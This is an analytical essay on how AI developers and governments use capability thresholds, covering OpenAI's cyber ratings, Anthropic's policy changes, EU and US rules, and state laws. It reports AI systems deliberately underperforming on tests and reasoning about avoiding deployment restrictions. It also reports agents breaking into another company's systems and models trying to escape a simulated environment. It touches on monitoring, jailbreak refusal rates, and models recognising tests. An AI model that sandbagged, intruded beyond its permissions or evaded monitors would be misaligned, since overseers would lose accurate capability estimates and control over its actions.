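In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold for cyber capability but expected models to cross it soon. It then began planning as though every new model might. The first model it treated as High in this area was GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming.

The decision relied on what OpenAI calls "canary thresholds". OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It assigned one benchmark to each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

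OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) allows a comparison with the model before it, GPT-5.2-Codex:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | about the same | about the same |
| Flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated network attacks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the benchmark for consistency. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so a gap of three percentage points is about three successes in 102 attempts, which chance could easily produce. If CVE-Bench alone determined the designations, the evidence for designating the two models differently was weak, though the improvement on simulated networks was larger.

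The network test is also lenient, which suits a test meant to rule out a capability. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds only 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>). OpenAI considered passing all three benchmarks necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because no defenders were trying to stop the model, so it concluded only that it could not rule out High.

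Some outside evidence weighed against rating GPT-5.3-Codex High. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of realistic, multi-stage attacks. It scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86 percent against 68) but slightly lower on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72 percent against 75). A company that required proof before acting could have cited these results to justify leaving the model below High.

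Public statements were less careful than the system card. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and set up monitors to look for suspicious use. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the monitors send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. Logged-in users kept access to the full model by default, but those who often used its riskier functions had to verify their identity. Outsiders could rerun the public CVE-Bench and try to get past the safeguards, but could not see the fuller report that the Safety Advisory Group used to judge the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI kept that report private because parts of it might help attackers.

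### When a threshold limits uncertainty

In all three cases, the company acted because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. Whether a company acts can therefore depend on how sure it must be that a model is below the threshold. Suppose that, after testing, experts put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 20 percent. With the same threshold and test results, a company that adds safeguards unless the chance is below 5 percent would add them, but a company that adds them only when the ability is more likely than not wouldn't.

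The cautious rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because they can avoid the safeguards only if they have good evidence that a model is below the threshold. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, a developer with poor tests may never have to apply any. The drawback of the cautious rule is that the public learns less from a "High" rating, which may mean that a model can do something dangerous or that its developer doesn't know whether it can.

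Ruling out an ability is also getting harder. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests so that refusing can't make a model look less capable, but this doesn't correct for deliberate wrong answers.

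In these cases, the company could act cautiously without giving up much, because it could add safeguards and still release the model. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only a moderate amount to the cost of running Claude. If the required response is to stop training, a company that can't rule out that its model has reached the threshold has much more to lose, and it may prefer to change the rule.

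### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to halt training until the required protections were ready. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

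TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports three reasons Anthropic scaled back its safety policy. First, its biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one, which made it hard to use thresholds as clear lines that governments and other companies would support. Second, the American government had turned against strict regulation, so a federal law was unlikely soon. Third, strict promises that bound only Anthropic would hold it back while others continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe by letting the least careful developers set the pace.

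The uncertainty behind the first reason had led Anthropic to add protections in 2025, but it was now a reason to give up on thresholds as automatic triggers. The two positions are compatible if the question is how burdensome a response the uncertainty justifies. Classifiers were worth adding on a suspicion, but Anthropic no longer thought it should halt by itself on that basis.

Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and a regular Risk Report, with outside reviewers. It kept the ASL-3 protections and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should have to do.

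In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but argued that people had relied on its promises and that future agreements between laboratories and governments would now be harder. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, replied that making such specific commitments had been the mistake. thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can revise it at any time. He also argued that if the industry-wide list is what safety requires, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

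Kaplan may be right about the effects of a pause by one company, but the complaint about trust holds either way. A promise to stop is mainly useful to others when the company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as those reasons grew stronger.

In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding, by 1 January 2027, at least as many serious jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers as all its reward-seeking volunteers combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can compare the dates and wording in the roadmap, but Anthropic itself made the comparison with the volunteers.

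### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

Astra reached a threshold before OpenAI had fully worked out what reaching it would require. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that the framework did not specify those safeguards. OpenAI defined many of them only after it had the model.

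OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" finding on 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, and announced it the next day. The company paused work that didn't meet its stricter security rules, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

OpenAI was already dealing with an accident from July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the accident and Astra's test results, so it isn't a clear example of a threshold stopping development.

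OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

On 1 September OpenAI went further and designated Astra Critical, its first model at that level. This time it claimed positive evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts supervising,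 Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when a browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

The published examples, a browser and an operating system, are impressive, but OpenAI has released only part of the evidence it used to judge whether they amount to the "many" well-protected systems in the threshold's wording.

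Some of that evidence is unusually easy to check. OpenAI was reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real. Ordinary customers can't repeat the tests, because the results came from a less restricted version than the one they can use.

#### The decision to release

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, instead of grading models after safeguards as it did under the 2023 version. It decided that Astra's safeguards met this standard and released the model that month. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

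In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts seeking cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. Refusals alone would not be enough, because an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about eight attempts if the attempts were independent. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch much of the rest, but its September announcement did not include a figure for all the layers together.

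OpenAI also worried that Astra could cause harm without a malicious user directing it. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face accident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, unless Astra recognised the test. After release, OpenAI kept running a second monitor that can stop an agent partway through its work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that false alarms could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

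Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework during these events because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. By early December it had apparently not published the new version, but a post of 18 November indicates its direction. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's standards. These reviews apply at every stage, so a model can fail one without crossing a new capability threshold.

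### Anthropic's findings in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. It had left open whether Claude Opus 4 reached the equivalent of CB-1. The CB-2 finding matters more for the model's release and is harder to check, because an outsider would need an agreed definition of "novel" and a version of the model without its usual refusals.

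Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research, according to its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The new definitions may well be better, but anyone comparing models from different months has to check which definition each assessment used.

The AI-research threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

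As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But no test of a released model could confirm or refute the statement about research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is the closest thing to an outside check, and it was too imprecise to show whether that statement is true. Investors have some protection, because a company can face legal claims over false statements in such a filing.

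Three weeks later, Amodei (2026) described how Anthropic was slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and other safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety work.

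Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to any incident. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it was pausing by choice, for a period it could set and end itself. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but unless it gives someone access, they can't check when training begins or whether staff have stopped using a new model for research.

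## How do the European Union and the United States tie testing to a threshold?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own thresholds and could rewrite them when they became inconvenient, but a law can take away some of that choice. The European Union sets a public threshold for training compute, and a company whose model exceeds it must test for dangerous abilities, largely against levels that the company sets. The US government has set a secret capability threshold for hacking and lets developers decide whether to take part.

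### Heron in Brussels

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could cause serious harm across the EU. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. If training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model has these capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise.

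Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, just over the threshold. The developer must also count the computation it uses for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so it can't get below the threshold by moving work out of the main training run.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The notice could therefore arrive months before there is a model to test.

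When it submits the notice, the developer may argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite its compute. It would need good evidence, such as results showing that Heron is well behind the leading models. This argument gets easier to make as the frontier advances, because a model trained with a given amount of compute falls further behind the best. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, Heron stays in the class. The Commission can also change the figure of 10<sup>25</sup> without new legislation.

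The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The developer can ask for a new assessment after six months.

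This power could cover the small distilled models that a compute threshold misses, but someone has to notice them first. It also gives developers less warning than the compute threshold does, because they may learn of the designation after their model is on sale.

The duties also apply only if a developer places its model on the EU market. A company that trains a model in California and uses it only for its own research there may never be subject to them, even if the model is its most capable.

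### A shared procedure with private pass marks

Once Heron is in the class, the Act requires its developer to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No such standards existed when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Most of the practical detail comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

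Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

If Heron's developer has signed, it runs light tests during development at points it has chosen, such as particular dates or amounts of compute. Before release it must do a full assessment covering four dangers:

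- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each danger, the developer sets out "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. It must define them in terms of what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier its models have reached. These rules address vague wording and missing numbers, two of the weaknesses that SaferAI's researchers found in company frameworks.

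The EU has a common trigger and much of a common testing protocol, but no common capability threshold, because the Code lets each company set its own tiers. Suppose the model Heron completes an attack on a simulated network in 30 percent of runs. It would cross the threshold of a company that set its tier at 20 percent but not of one that set it at 50, although both had followed the Code. Both companies would have to justify their choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office could object that 50 percent is too high, but the Code contains no figure it could cite.

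The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If it isn't, the developer must either add safeguards and assess the model again or hold the model back, but no official has to approve the release.

#### Outside testers

The Code requires evaluation by qualified outsiders as well as by the developer. The developer can skip the outside tests if it shows that Heron is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early enough and couldn't find anyone suitable.

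The second exception is hard to avoid while good testers are so scarce. It could also be easy to exploit, since the developer decides what access, time and pay to offer testers. The Code limits this by requiring a serious search and setting expectations for testers' working conditions. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, far more than the three to five hours that OpenAI gave each of its biology experts for ChatGPT agent.

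The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, its tests and its safeguards, normally by the day of release. It may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and provides an interim version. The office could therefore see the main evidence only after customers have the model. The developer must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, which partly accounts for improvements made after release.

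### What the Commission can do about it

The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may require access through the developer's ordinary interface or at a deeper technical level, including access to source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

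If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

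No fine under these powers seems to have been made public in their first four months. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because enforcement starts with correspondence and requests for documents, which the Commission does not have to announce. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's power to evaluate is the closest thing the European system has to an official test, but crossing a capability threshold doesn't trigger it. The Commission uses it when the paperwork is inadequate or someone raises an alarm, so a developer with an adequate report but a badly chosen tier might never face an official test.

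### The American order

An American executive order instructs federal agencies and can't by itself impose duties on private companies. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

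The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which Heron's developer could ask the government whether a model still in development met the threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences first.

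The 30 days thus come before a limited release, and the order doesn't specify how much longer the public must wait. Section 3 also doesn't specify what happens if the tests go badly. A developer whose model crosses the threshold is invited to give access, and accepting doesn't commit it to changing its plans. The section also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

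The American system assesses danger more directly than the European one and may give officials time with a model before anyone else has it, but it covers only one danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. A central store of sensitive details about models would also attract spies and criminals.

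#### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

A White House official confirmed that the agencies met their deadline at the start of August, and described talks about the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

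The White House framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, OpenAI's Sam Altman had disclosed that the company submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or even reveal that a review took place. Astra's case doesn't show whether the model met the threshold or whether the review changed anything about its release.

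A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

The government has become less open about its other AI tests. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre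 more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

#### How voluntary is it?

Several critics doubt that developers are really free to decline. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release.

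The centre is a left-leaning advocacy group that opposes the administration on many subjects, but a think tank on the right had already made the same argument. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was a system of preapproval.

These events are good evidence that the government can influence when a powerful model reaches the public, but weaker evidence about the threshold, because they all happened before the agencies had finished the framework. The government used export law to limit access to Fable, and it could have done so without any benchmark. If officials can restrict a model regardless of test results, staying below the threshold doesn't protect developers, who may take part mainly to avoid angering the government.

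Ropes & Gray, a law firm, expected voluntary participation to become a requirement in practice in another way. Once most large developers take part, customers, investors and courts may come to see the review as ordinary care, and a company that stays out will have to explain why. The firm also warned that foreign developers might hesitate to give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency, or that their governments might object.

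#### One official, two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The relevant sentence in the order is awkward, but this reading is reasonable because the order clearly lets the director determine the threshold and names nobody else to decide whether a particular model meets it.

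A benchmark might test the wrong skill, or testers might use poor tools and underestimate a model. Such errors are likely enough to matter. If the people who designed the benchmark also judge the results, they may miss the errors, and no one else has access to the evidence. The NSA knows the subject well because it also breaks into foreign networks, but it has its own interests in what a powerful hacking model can do and who else gets to use it.

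The federation proposes that research centres with federal funding, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on AI companies for income. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way, with separate assessors checking a service before an agency authorises it.

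This would give independence from developers, though it would take some time and money. It would give less independence from the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. An assessor that relies on the department for contracts may be reluctant to say that the NSA's benchmark is bad. Even so, a second group of experts inside the classified system would be better than none, and the government would not have to reveal anything to the public.

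The federation also wants NIST, the US standards institute, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These partners get powerful tools before their competitors do, and applicants currently can't tell what would qualify them.

### Is there a good reason to keep the threshold secret?

The case for keeping the test itself secret is strong. Published tasks could leak into training data. A realistic hacking test may contain unfixed software flaws, and a list of the tasks an agency considers difficult could show an adversary where American defences are weak.

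Some of this argument also applies to the pass mark. A developer that knew the pass mark could weaken a model slightly, score just below it and avoid the extra attention. But this matters much less in a voluntary scheme, where a developer can avoid review by not asking for one, than it would if the government made the tests compulsory.

A secret threshold also stops developers from preparing. Ropes & Gray noted that a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that there was no public consultation where outside experts could criticise the criteria. Heron's developer can calculate whether the European rule will cover the model while it is still planning the training run, but under the American rule it would have to build enough of Heron to test and then ask whether it qualifies.

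Large companies may be able to work out the secret anyway. Suppose a developer has saved 100 versions of a model, ordered from least to most capable, and may ask the government whether any of them is covered. If it starts with the middle version and halves the range after each answer, seven questions are enough to find the first covered version, because 2<sup>7</sup> = 128. A small developer with one model learns only whether that model is covered. The government could limit the number of questions, but companies in regular contact with officials would still learn more than companies without that contact.

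There is already some evidence of unequal access. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview. Stan also reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

The government could keep the tasks classified and still publish a description of the ability it is worried about, the kind of attacker and tools that testers assume, how certain they must be, and how many models they have reviewed and designated. UK AISI has published how often models completed its 32-step network attack, and OpenAI has published the definition of its Critical cyber level, without telling attackers how to break into anything.

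Publishing this much would also help outsiders judge the threshold over time. If the number of covered models fell sharply next year, they could ask whether the models had changed or the NSA had changed the threshold. At the moment, they would not know the number had fallen. Security concerns justify keeping the tasks secret, and perhaps the pass mark, but not the rules of the process.

### California and New York

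State laws cover companies based on compute and revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. At 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Heron would come under the European rule but would need more than eight times as much compute to come under the Californian one.

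A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk and explains how it tests for them and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, the developer publishes a report with a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, an area where European law is weaker.

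California therefore requires developers to set thresholds, write them down and follow them. It doesn't specify the levels, require an outside test or let officials block a model. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. The law is useful mostly for what it makes developers disclose.

Companies may write one document to comply with the law and another for themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also separate from its main safety framework. A company may have an honest reason for this, such as separating promises it can be fined for breaking from goals it may revise. But state officials can only hold it to the compliance document, and the more demanding thresholds may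 be in the other one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and a duty to publish and follow a safety framework. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most such incidents in California. A new state office will oversee the companies.

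### Does Amodei's proposal contain a threshold?

Dario Amodei's outline of federal legislation, published on 30 November 2026, includes a capability threshold, but he has not proposed a level for it. The last of the five principles in the outline, which Amodei calls early, is "pacing the frontier of AI". It would let authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the principle in the same way and uses the words "capacity thresholds". Neither article gives a figure for the threshold or a test that would show when a model had reached it.

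Two of the other principles have their own triggers. One would make testing compulsory for all frontier models, whatever their level of dangerous ability. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's proposal that government agencies, or testers they license, examine risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then apply a risk threshold, blocking a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

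Under another principle, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones to improve future models. This trigger is useful if the worry is how quickly capabilities advance, because it measures the jump from earlier models. But a series of smaller jumps might never trigger the wait unless the law also specified a fixed model for comparison. A company framework that compares each model with its predecessor has the same weakness.

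Amodei's plan goes further than either existing system by letting authorities stop a company from training a model or using it internally because it had crossed a capability level. The Commission can withdraw a model from the market, and the American government has used export controls. The plan would require a law that sets the level or gives an agency the power to set it. Courts would then have to resolve the difficulties that the words "significantly" and "novel" cause in company frameworks.

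#### The October draft

Amodei's critics point out that Anthropic had recently backed a much weaker proposal. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from the company. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

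California's law uses the same figures to define which dangers a company must assess, whereas the draft would have required the government to establish that they had been met before it could act. The draft's limit is therefore a risk threshold, and as usual with such thresholds, the harm is difficult to estimate in advance. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

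Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. The Common Dreams article *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him and reports that the October draft would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with the rules. The essay and the draft are hard to reconcile, and the bills Anthropic supports next year will be the best evidence of which one reflects its position.

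Common Dreams also reports a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project. They think that regulating one model at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, and that companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection has some force, especially against treating a pass as proof of safety, because testers can fail to bring out a model's full abilities and models can recognise tests. But a test that finds a dangerous ability is still useful, and a law could require safeguards whenever testers can't rule one out, as the companies' own practice did in 2025.

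No such law is imminent. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to work on AI, but one political scientist whom Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. In September 2026, Trump instead endorsed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document in which six technology companies agreed to adopt internal controls, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations.

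### The rules side by side

The first four rows describe existing arrangements, although New York's takes effect in January 2027. The last is a proposal.

| | Trigger | Who measures | Test | Consequence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | More than 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer counts compute and tests the model; outside evaluators also test, with exceptions; Commission can evaluate | Four dangers, against capability tiers set by the developer | Safeguards and reports; Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines | Official list of models with systemic risk; summaries of some company documents |
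| **US Executive Order 14409** | Classified level of cyber ability | NSA director sets the level; developer chooses whether to ask | Classified cyber benchmark | Invitation to give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | The order, but not the framework, threshold or results |
| **California SB 53** | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Developer's own tests and thresholds for catastrophic risk | Duty to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents; fines, but no power to block | Company framework and a report on each new model |
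| **New York RAISE Act** | Same compute and revenue figures as California | Developer | Developer's own tests under its framework | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Company framework |
| **Amodei's outline** | Frontier status for testing; an unspecified capability level for matching safeguards | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks | Authorities could block training, internal use or release | Serious incidents; sensitive details go to evaluators or regulators |

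## What have governments tested together, and what have they promised?

The European Union and the United States set their thresholds separately, although their ministers had promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to work on shared ones. Since then, governments have run several joint tests and agreed on much about how to test, but they have not agreed on a threshold.

### Two promises in Seoul

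Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or in other ways, and they agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

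A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement of their own. They agreed to work on identifying the point at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons and a model that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals to discuss before the Paris summit. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign.

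The companies kept much of their promise, at least on paper. More than a dozen had published frameworks by mid-2025, though SaferAI found their thresholds mostly vague. The ministers' work does not seem to have produced a shared threshold. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how the hosts of the Paris summit shifted from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

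This may be partly because a company could keep its promise alone by writing a document, while the ministers needed everyone to agree on the same threshold. The governments had also set no penalty for failing to agree on one.

Campaigners then tried to revive the idea with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. In announcing the call, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA, 2025) argued that national rules could not manage a technology that crosses borders. The deadline is weeks away, and governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement.

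### The British and American tests of 2024

Late in 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the developers released them. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the two institutes published a joint report on each model.

The reports mainly compared each new model with older ones. On the American institute's set of 40 public hacking challenges, for instance, o1 solved 45 percent and the best older model 35 percent, a difference of four challenges. A government can infer from this that o1 is probably somewhat better at hacking, but not whether it is too good, because neither institute had set a level at which it would object. The institutes also didn't say whether the developers should release the models, and both reports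 came out after the models had been released.

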